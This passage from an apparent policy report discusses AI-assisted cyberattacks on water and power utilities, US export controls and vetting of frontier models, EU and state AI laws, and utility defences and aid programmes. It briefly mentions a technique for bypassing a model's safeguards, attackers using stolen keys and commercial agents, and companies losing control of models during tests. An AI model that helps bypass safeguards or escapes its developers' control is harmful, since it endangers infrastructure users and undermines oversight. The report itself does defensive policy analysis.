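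Stamos also argued that regulating the models themselves would achieve little in the end, because open-weight Chinese models would be "way past mythos" within a year. Six months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos on UK AISI's three ranges, so his forecast looks about right.

One argument for restricting access is that even a temporary restriction gives defenders a head start, which UK AISI calls "preparation time". How much this helps depends on how long defenders take to fix their systems.

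Suppose a closed model becomes able to attack a certain controller on 1 January. The developer restricts the model, and an open-weight model gains the same ability six months later. The table uses invented figures to show how long a utility would be exposed to attackers who can use only public models.

| Invented repair, started on 1 January unless stated | Time needed | Exposure without the restriction | Exposure with a six-month delay |
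|---|---|---|---|
| Install a software update | 1 month | 1 month | None |
| Separate the office and control networks | 9 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| Replace the controller | 24 months | 24 months | 18 months |
| Replace the controller, starting on 1 July | 24 months | 30 months | 24 months |

For a controller that takes two years to replace, the delay removes only a quarter of the exposure. It helps more when a utility replaces many controllers at a steady pace. A utility that replaces 100 over two years will have replaced 25 by the time the open-weight model appears. The delay protects those 25 completely and shortens the exposure of the rest, so total exposure falls by 44%, from 1,200 controller-months to 675.

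The illustration favors restriction because it assumes that no attacker gets into the restricted model, that the utility learns of the danger on the first day, and that older models couldn't already attack the same equipment. The last assumption is often false. Many utilities have weaknesses that much less capable models can exploit, and delaying access to the newest model doesn't protect those utilities.

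It also treats the new ability as a single event, but another closed model will probably appear before the utility has replaced half of its controllers, and an open-weight model with the same abilities will follow. A six-month delay is enough for a software company that can issue an update in weeks. An operator with two-year replacement cycles can't replace its equipment in response to each new model, so the best use of the delay is to add protections around the old equipment that are quicker to install.

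Together, the two arguments suggest judging each restriction by whether an equally capable model is already free to download. If one is, as with the flaws in Amazon's report, the restriction mostly burdens defenders. If not, as with Mythos 5 in June, the restriction gives defenders roughly as much time as downloadable models take to catch up, provided that defenders have access in the meantime.

### Which models do attackers use?

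Attackers used commercial models in nearly all the reported cases in which the model is known, including the Monterrey intrusion and the case of a low-skilled attacker that Amazon described.

This pattern partly reflects who does the reporting. Anthropic can find misuse of Claude in its own logs, but no company has logs of a model running on an attacker's machine. The Monterrey and Amazon cases are better evidence because investigators worked from files the attackers left behind, and those files would have revealed an open-weight model just as readily. But both attacks took place last winter, when open-weight models were much weaker.

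Attackers seem to prefer commercial models for some of the same reasons as other customers. A subscription includes a finished agent and doesn't require a server. The best closed models also handle long tasks better, where one uncorrected mistake can ruin everything that follows. Mozilla, which advocates open models, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open-weight models become able to complete tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The AI newsletter Interconnects observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model even though open ones have improved.

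An attacker with a stolen key gets all this without paying, whereas running a large open-weight model costs money even though the files are free. The Russian-speaking group that tried to access an unreleased Claude model evidently thought a few months' lead was worth the effort.

That preference may not last. The agent that helped the testers in Yu and colleagues' experiment ran on an open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. If attackers switch to open-weight models, AI companies will find fewer cases of misuse in their logs, even if the number of attacks stays the same or rises.

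## What do governments require of AI companies?

The EU and California require the largest AI developers to assess their models for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. Of the laws discussed below, only China's make companies check who their users are. The strongest American intervention was an export-control order in June 2026 that took two Anthropic models offline for nearly three weeks. Most US government measures on model releases since then have been voluntary for companies, at least officially.

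### The June order on vetting

American officials became alarmed in April, when Anthropic told them how good its Mythos model was at finding software flaws. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that President Trump postponed signing a similar policy in May because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead. Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) (Executive Order 14409).

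The order told federal agencies to set up a voluntary review. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days. The government and the developer then choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The 30 days come before release to these partners, so the public may wait longer, although news reports often described the 30 days as coming before public release.

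The section on reviews expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Another section instructs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It relies on existing criminal laws and creates no new offences.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a binding order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. It gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

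The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the directive a stark contradiction of the order signed ten days earlier. The directive did contradict the order in spirit, but the legal case is weaker. The order's promise not to create a licensing system applies only to its section on voluntary reviews, and it leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, including the export-control powers the Commerce Department used. A developer can therefore receive a binding order about a model whether it stays out of the voluntary review or takes part fully.

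The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a Semafor report that there were more than 100 of them. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

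On the day the controls ended, Anthropic publicly promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. There is no public evidence that the government demanded the rest, but Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse because its main product had just been offline.

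### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although no published order required it to. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported on 26 June that the model would go only to customers approved by the administration, about 20 at first. OpenAI said it had agreed to the limit at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". It made the model generally available on 9 July, the day after Axios reported that the administration had given its approval.

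The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI cooperated because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That seems likely, since OpenAI had planned an open launch and judged that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold. But OpenAI also acknowledged that the model might pose unforeseen risks, so it had some reason of its own to start with a small release.

### From a secret framework to an accord

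In July the government seemed to extend its control beyond releases to companies' choice of customers. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing CNBC's anonymous sources, that Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House called participation voluntary.

Officials showed AI companies the finished review framework, or something close to it, on 4 August but decided not to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules", according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Some of the framework's contents leaked. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that it left out open models.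 But officials told the industry that they were considering including them, according to Mitchell (2026), in the Daily Signal article *SCOOP*.

Exempting open-weight models from the voluntary American review is odd from a security point of view, since a review before release matters most for models that nobody can recall afterwards. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the review would be unlikely to reach their developers. Including open-weight models would mainly affect American ones such as Amazon's Ergo, which are further behind.

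On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and set up board committees to review the auditors' reports. The accord allows for turning these steps into law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). None of the steps that article describes involves checking customers, although an auditor could examine such checks if a company counted them among its controls.

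In December, a White House task force met the six companies and set a deadline under the accord for hiring the auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the deadline is 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January.

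| Date in 2026 | Federal action | Did the company have to comply? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on vetting | No; the order binds only federal agencies |
| 12 to 30 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes |
| 26 June to 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol limited to approved customers | Not formally; OpenAI agreed to a request |
| August | Unpublished review framework | No |
| 29 September | Joint Commitment | No; Trump called it "morally binding" |
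| 31 December | Deadline for hiring auditors | No |

### What the laws require

The EU has the most detailed binding rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

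A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, whereas the code requires extensive measures against it. A developer that follows the code must assess the risk that its model will help with cyberattacks, and must test the model with access to tools and a harness, not only by asking it single questions. If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must restrict the model or withhold it until it has added safeguards. The code lists access controls and staged release among the possible safeguards, so a developer can comply by vetting customers or choose other measures.

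The code also requires a developer to send the authorities a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the disruption must be irreversible, the requirement might not cover an attack on a power plant that shut down for four days and then restarted, even if investigators could show that an agent had helped the attackers.

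The EU's stricter rules for "high-risk" systems mostly don't cover this kind of misuse because they depend on a system's intended purpose. They can apply to a product meant to control a city's water supply safely, but may not apply to a general coding agent used to attack that supply, since its seller never intended that use. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would make it harder for sellers of general-purpose systems to avoid the rules with a disclaimer, but the EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

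California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and describe how they secure the weights of unreleased models. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight and the incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An attack in which a person directed an agent step by step, as in Monterrey, would not meet that part of the definition, regardless of the damage.

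New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report. According to the law firm Mintz (2026), Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits of frontier models, while the other two states' laws require only disclosure.

At the start of 2026, Britain had no law specifically for frontier AI developers. The AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' cooperation, and the criminal law on computer misuse applies to the attacker.

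China regulates AI services offered to its public. Since 2023, providers of services that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment. A provider that finds a customer using its service for something illegal must act against the customer, keep records and tell the authorities. Separate rules on synthetic content, which cover generated text, require providers to verify users' identities, for example through a phone number or identity card. These duties apply to services in China and don't cover a foreigner who downloads a Chinese model.

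| Rules | Risk assessment | Incident reports | Security of weights | Customer verification | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Yes, including cyberattacks | Yes, with deadlines | Yes | Optional | Yes, for developers that sign |
| California SB 53 | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes, for unreleased models | No | Yes |
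| New York RAISE Act | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes | No | No; due on 1 January 2027 |
| UK | Voluntary testing | No dedicated AI duty | No dedicated AI duty | No | No dedicated law at the start of 2026 |
| China, public AI services | Yes, for some services | Illegal use | No specific rule for weights | Yes | Yes |

### Does any law make companies check who runs an agent?

China's identity rule comes closest to requiring companies to know who is using an agent, but it was written for services that generate content rather than for agents that run commands. It also identifies only the account holder, who may have lent or sold the account. None of the American or European laws in the table requires a developer or reseller to establish who a customer is. US sanctions forbid dealings with certain people and organisations, which gives companies a reason to screen customers, but they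 don't impose a general duty to verify customers' identities.

The United States came closer to such a duty with cloud computing. In January 2021, President Trump signed an order telling the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. The department's January 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies to collect names, addresses, payment details and network addresses, verify foreign customers' identities, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with hacking.

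That proposal appears never to have become a final rule. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order, which had called for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order remained in force, so the department still had a basis for identity checks.

Even a final rule would have left large gaps. The rule targeted services that let customers install and run software of their choice, so it could have covered a foreigner who rented a server to run an open-weight model. It probably would not have covered someone who only used Claude or GPT through an API. It also would not have required the same checks on American customers.

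Requiring companies to verify everyone who uses a chatbot would be expensive and intrusive, and it would mostly affect people who pose no risk. Limiting the requirement to customers who run agents for long periods or ask for advanced security work would spare most users. Companies already do some of this verification in their trusted-access programmes. A law could set a common minimum and extend it to resellers, which have a commercial reason to ask fewer questions than their competitors.

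### Who should bear the duties?

OpenAI published a cybersecurity action plan in April 2026. Four of its five parts cover wider access to defensive tools, coordination between government and industry, tighter security around models with strong hacking abilities, and "preserving visibility and control in deployment". The fifth is about users.

These are reasonable aims, and they also suit OpenAI's business. OpenAI sells defensive AI, so it gains when more organisations adopt such tools. If lawmakers required visibility and control, OpenAI could comply far more easily than competitors that publish their models' weights.

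Gardhouse and colleagues distinguish the developer of the model, the provider that builds a system around it, and the deployer that uses the system, and they start from what each can know and do. The developer has the most expertise, and some safeguards work best in the model itself, where one change protects every product built on it. But the developer cannot foresee every harness or network in which its model will run. The provider and deployer know more about the harness and network, but depend on the developer for information about the model's weaknesses.

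Under recent changes to the EU AI Act, a business that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply technical documents, disclose known failures and give access for testing. It is exempt from these obligations if it has clearly stated that customers should not adapt its system in that way.

This arrangement is better at preventing accidents than attacks. A water company that deploys an agent has good reason to find and prevent the agent's faults. A gang may also fit the legal definition of a deployer, but it won't carry out a risk assessment. Duties meant to stop misuse therefore have to fall on the businesses between the model and the attacker, including hosts and resellers, because they can refuse service or pass on a warning. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine, no such business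 is involved.

### The dispute over government gatekeeping

The strongest complaint about the June directive is that it had little factual basis, since Anthropic and Alex Stamos had found no capability in the bypass that other public models lacked. The government may have known more, but it can't persuade outsiders that the shutdown was necessary with evidence it hasn't published.

Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale that might prevent another shutdown. It would rate each method of bypassing a model's safeguards by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic's account of its tests, the technique that prompted the directive would score low on added ability. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that would have kept its product on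 sale, but agreed criteria would still give officials and companies a specific basis for debating a shutdown before it happens.

Restrictions also delay defenders' work. The directive took Mythos 5 away from the organisations that were using it to find and fix flaws. A 30-day review can have a similar effect, because the government sees the model before the trusted partners do. If an equally capable open-weight model appears four to seven months after a closed one, and the open-weight model's developer does not slow down, a month's delay uses up a seventh to a quarter of the defenders' head start. The review adds no delay if it runs alongside testing that the company would have done anyway.

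Favouritism is the other main worry. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was choosing each company's customers with "No law. No process. No oversight." The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples, in which a president secretly gives one political party early access to a new model or holds up a competitor of a company he has invested in. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of AI when it restricted the company's models, so it is hard to be confident that it treated Anthropic like any other company.

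Such suspicions are impossible to check because the framework is secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the framework after finalising it. Fortune (2026) reported in August that much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for it to be published, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the secrecy favoured the large companies that had seen the framework. There is a fair case for keeping the NSA's tests classified, since they could reveal what the agency knows about hacking, but it doesn't apply to the timetable, the grounds for a decision or the means of appeal.

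The reply to all these objections is that otherwise the companies that profit from releasing a model decide whether to release it. OpenAI decided on its own that its safeguards were good enough to release GPT-6 Astra. The companies have also lost control of their models during tests. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models, according to Forlini. Customers and competitors can't judge such risks from outside, and a waterworks that is attacked had no say in the release.

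Some of the critics accept this argument. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by law. The Center for American Progress says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and suggests that Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The EU already has a version of this power. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and fine the developer if it refuses, though the developer can challenge the fine in court.

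A temporary power would still have to work within hours if attackers were already using a model against an electrical grid, and courts rarely move that fast. In other fields, officials can usually act first but must justify the order within days. Under such a deadline, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge its evidence against Fable 5 in June, while the model was still offline.

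## How much depends on the defences of infrastructure operators?

In the attacks reported so far, utilities' defences have probably mattered more than restrictions on access to AI models, because the attackers relied on old, well-known weaknesses. Once a waterworks takes a controller off the public internet, attackers can't connect to it directly, whichever AI model they use. But many utilities lack the money or staff for even simple protections, and the aid programmes of 2026 seem to have reached few of them.

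### The case for fixing old weaknesses first

An AI company's safeguards affect only the people who use its models. Fixing a security flaw at a waterworks also protects it from state hackers, people with open-weight models and people who use no AI. The hackers who stopped pumps in Minnesota in July may not have used a commercial agent. If they did not, stricter control of access to such agents would have made no difference.

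The known AI-assisted intrusions also support this view. Dragos found that they relied on misused login details and on connections between office and control networks. In Monterrey, an ordinary login requirement kept the attacker out of the gateway.

Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers once had to get hold of a device or study its manuals before attacking it. AI saves them much of that work, but the weaknesses are the same. Mueller's company sells defences, so he has a reason to draw attention to what operators should buy.

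But the record can't show that old weaknesses are the only ones that matter, because attackers have little reason to try anything harder while simple methods work. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened test network in every run, so a utility that closed its obvious gaps might still be vulnerable to the strongest models. Attackers would then need those models, however, and AI companies restrict the hacking abilities of their strongest models most tightly. Better defences at utilities would therefore make controlling access to AI models more useful.

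### What each protection does

| Protection | What it involves | Effect on an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Taking controllers off the public internet | Staff work on site or connect through a guarded link | Stops strangers from connecting directly, but not an intruder already inside the utility |
| Strong authentication | No factory-set or shared passwords, and a second proof of identity for remote logins | Stops many break-ins at the start and makes it harder to move between systems |
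| Separating office and control networks | Data crosses only at a few guarded points | Stops or slows an intruder on the way from the office to the pumps |
| Monitoring inside OT | Software and staff look for unusual connections and commands | Reveals an intruder who has got past the other barriers, and shortens the time they have |
| Manual operation and recovery | Trained staff, spare parts and saved copies of controller settings | Limits how long a disruption lasts |

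*The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) reports that federal agencies recommended the first two after the July attacks. The agencies told water systems to disconnect control equipment from the internet "where feasible". This isn't always feasible, because one operator may look after several pumping stations and, without remote access, would have to drive to each of them.

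Monitoring helps only if somebody responds. If an alarm goes off at two in the morning and nobody at the waterworks sees it until breakfast, the intruder has several hours to work. Staff have even less time to respond when the intruder uses an AI agent, as in Monterrey.

Manual operation still helps after every other protection has failed. Most of the utilities affected in July used it to keep water flowing. It also gives a company an alternative to shutting down when ransomware hits its office computers. However, a small crew that can run one treatment plant by hand for a day may not be able to run twenty pumping stations for a month.

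The barriers also have to become stronger if agents let attackers try more targets. Suppose a group attacks 20 utilities a month and gets into 5% of them, or one a month (the numbers are invented). If agents let the group attack 200 at the same success rate, it gets into ten. To bring that back to one, the utilities have to cut the success rate to 0.5%, for instance by adding a barrier that stops nine in ten of the attempts that used to succeed. If the new barrier relies on the same password as an existing one, an attacker who steals that password gets past both.

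### Why utilities fall behind

The United States has about 450 large and 4,500 medium-sized water systems, which serve most of the population. About 45,000 others each serve 3,300 people or fewer. According to Kramer and colleagues, about 80% of American water systems lack even basic protections. Their source is a senator's press release about proposed legislation, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

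Geller (2026) reports in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* that rural water systems usually have no security experts on staff and face severe shortages of money. Their small size makes specialists hard to afford. If a specialist costs $120,000 a year, a city of a million people pays 12 cents per resident, while a town of 3,000 pays $40. A town that small would do better to share a specialist with its neighbours, but somebody has to organise and pay for the arrangement.

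Known flaws in control equipment can also stay open for years, because the equipment runs for decades and operators often can't take it offline to install a fix (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*). People need water and electricity day and night, and a faulty update could itself interrupt the service. An operator who leaves a known flaw open until the next planned shutdown may therefore be making a sensible choice, provided that other barriers protect the device in the meantime.

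Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had cut the funding and staff of CISA, the federal agency that would normally help infrastructure operators use new AI models, and had proposed more cuts.

### Security rules for operators

In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to make cybersecurity a compulsory part of states' existing inspections of water systems by issuing a memo that reinterpreted existing regulations. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memo in court, and two associations of water utilities joined them, arguing that the EPA had exceeded its legal powers and skipped the public consultation that a new rule requires. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

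The utilities' complaint about cost was reasonable, since the memo created work without funding it. But the memo's withdrawal left the water sector with weaker rules than those for large American electricity companies, which have had binding security standards for more than a decade. The EPA can still require risk assessments and emergency plans, and can step in during an emergency. The duty to assess risks applies only to systems that serve more than 3,300 people, so the 45,000 smallest are exempt.

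The EU regulates the same kinds of operators more strictly. Its NIS2 Directive covers energy, transport, health, drinking water and wastewater, among other sectors. Operators must manage their security risks, prepare to keep the service running during an attack, and control who can log in. They must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For the most important operators, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Member states had until October 2024 to write these rules into national law, but most missed the deadline.

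NIS2 generally applies to medium-sized and larger organisations, meaning those with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in turnover and assets. Governments can add smaller ones that are critical, but a typical village waterworks is exempt. The EU and the United States therefore differ most in how they treat medium-sized and large utilities. Both mostly leave out small utilities, and a legal duty alone would not give these the staff to carry it out.

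A bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff would set tiered security standards for the American water sector and provide $600 million a year. Split evenly among roughly 50,000 systems, the money would give each one $12,000 a year, which would pay for more secure remote logins but not for a member of staff. Concentrating binding rules on the 5,000 or so larger systems would protect most of the population, and the money could then go mainly to the smaller ones.

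### What the aid programmes have reached

The White House has so far chosen voluntary help. On 31 August it launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month trial in Texas that uses volunteer experts and technology from private companies. A dozen companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Dragos, appeared at the launch, according to *'Watershed 250' test program in Texas looks to private sector* (Starks, 2026). Texas Cyber Command's announcement, *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026), says that participating utilities will get security assessments and practical help with repairs. It does not give a budget or say how many of the state's more than 7,400 public water systems will receive help. *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the results will inform a possible national expansion.

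Anthropic's October programme for critical infrastructure works through companies that utilities already employ. Its eleven founding partners include the consultancies Accenture and Deloitte, the security companies CrowdStrike and Dragos, and the equipment maker Rockwell Automation. This should spare small utilities from learning how to use the models. But *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) found it unclear who would pay for computing and how the partners would test fixes without disrupting service. In June, Anthropic had promised state, local, tribal and territorial governments up to $15 million in credits for its models, with up to $100,000 for each smaller government, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. By October, Anthropic had given models and technical support to more than half of the states.

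Twelve days after Anthropic's launch, Accenture, Dragos and the security training provider SANS Institute (2026) announced the Community Cyber Resilience Foundation. The founders committed about $10 million in money and services to give free monitoring software, equipment, installation and training to up to 500 small water, electricity and gas utilities in a first phase. That is about $20,000 per utility if all 500 take part. They estimate that more than 50,000 utilities may need such support, so the first phase would cover at most 1% of them.

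The founders also have something to gain. Accenture agreed in June to buy a majority stake in Dragos (Alspach, 2026, *Accenture Aims For OT Security Push With Dragos Deal*), and the foundation gives Dragos's software to utilities that might later pay for it. A utility with no monitoring still benefits, but it should find out what the software will cost when the free period ends.

The Water Watch Center, a joint project of volunteer hackers and the National Rural Water Association, started in August. It pays security companies to monitor rural water systems and advise their staff. The association is helping to provide this protection, although it was one of the two that fought the federal requirement in the EPA's memo. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reports that by late November the centre was working in 26 states and more than 100 systems had contacted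 it. The project seeks charitable grants, and its founder thinks the federal government will ultimately have to step in, according to *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* (Geller, 2026).

| Programme | Money announced | Scale announced |
|---|---|---|
| Project Watershed 250 | No figure | Texas; no number of utilities |
| Anthropic's infrastructure programme | No figure | 11 partner companies; no number of utilities |
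| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation | About $10 million | Up to 500 utilities in the first phase |
| Water Watch Center | No figure | More than 100 systems have made contact, in 26 states |

All four are new, and none appears to have published evidence that utilities have become harder to attack. An open letter from August, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, suggests what they could measure. It asks security companies to track how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. It also asks operators to treat security with the urgency of an ongoing incident, governments to fund essential services that lack staff or money, and AI companies to provide funding, training and access to models. *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft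 and more than 100 other organisations supported the letter. The letter sets no amounts or deadlines, so it is hard to hold its supporters accountable, though OpenAI announced its $1 billion programme for defenders a week later.

### Does AI help small utilities as much as their attackers?

No published study seems to compare the two, so the answer has to come from indirect evidence. AI is good at finding flaws. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026) reported that by early June, Anthropic's Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* expressed hope for "a permanent advantage for defenders". By October, the company had found that verifying and fixing flaws was much harder than finding them.

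That difference favours attackers over small utilities. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a utility needs 10 hours to find a flaw and 90 to test and install the fix. If AI cuts the search to one hour, the whole job still takes 91 hours, only 9% less. An attacker who needs 10 hours to find the flaw and 10 to prepare the attack might do both in two hours with AI, 90% less. The attacker can also fail and try again, whereas an engineer who installs a bad fix may cut off the town's water.

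AI can still help a small utility by reading logs that nobody has time for, explaining alarms or checking firewall settings. But Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) points out that many operators also need more people who understand the physical systems. Manufacturers of controllers seem better placed, because they can test a fix once and send it to thousands of customers. Those customers still have to install it, however, and Anthropic wrote when it launched its October programme that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

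The main reply to those who would put old weaknesses first is that models improve within months, while a utility may need a year to budget for new equipment and several more to install it. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told Sabin that attackers will always have the advantage as long as defence depends on "bureaucratic budget cycles and multiyear legislative processes".

Replacing controllers or rebuilding a network can take years, but a utility can often change a factory-set password in an afternoon and disconnect an exposed controller from the internet within days. Such steps would have blocked many of the attacks on record, and a utility that waits for AI companies to keep attackers out is taking an unnecessary risk. While the slower repairs are under way, AI companies can keep their strongest models from some attackers by restricting access.
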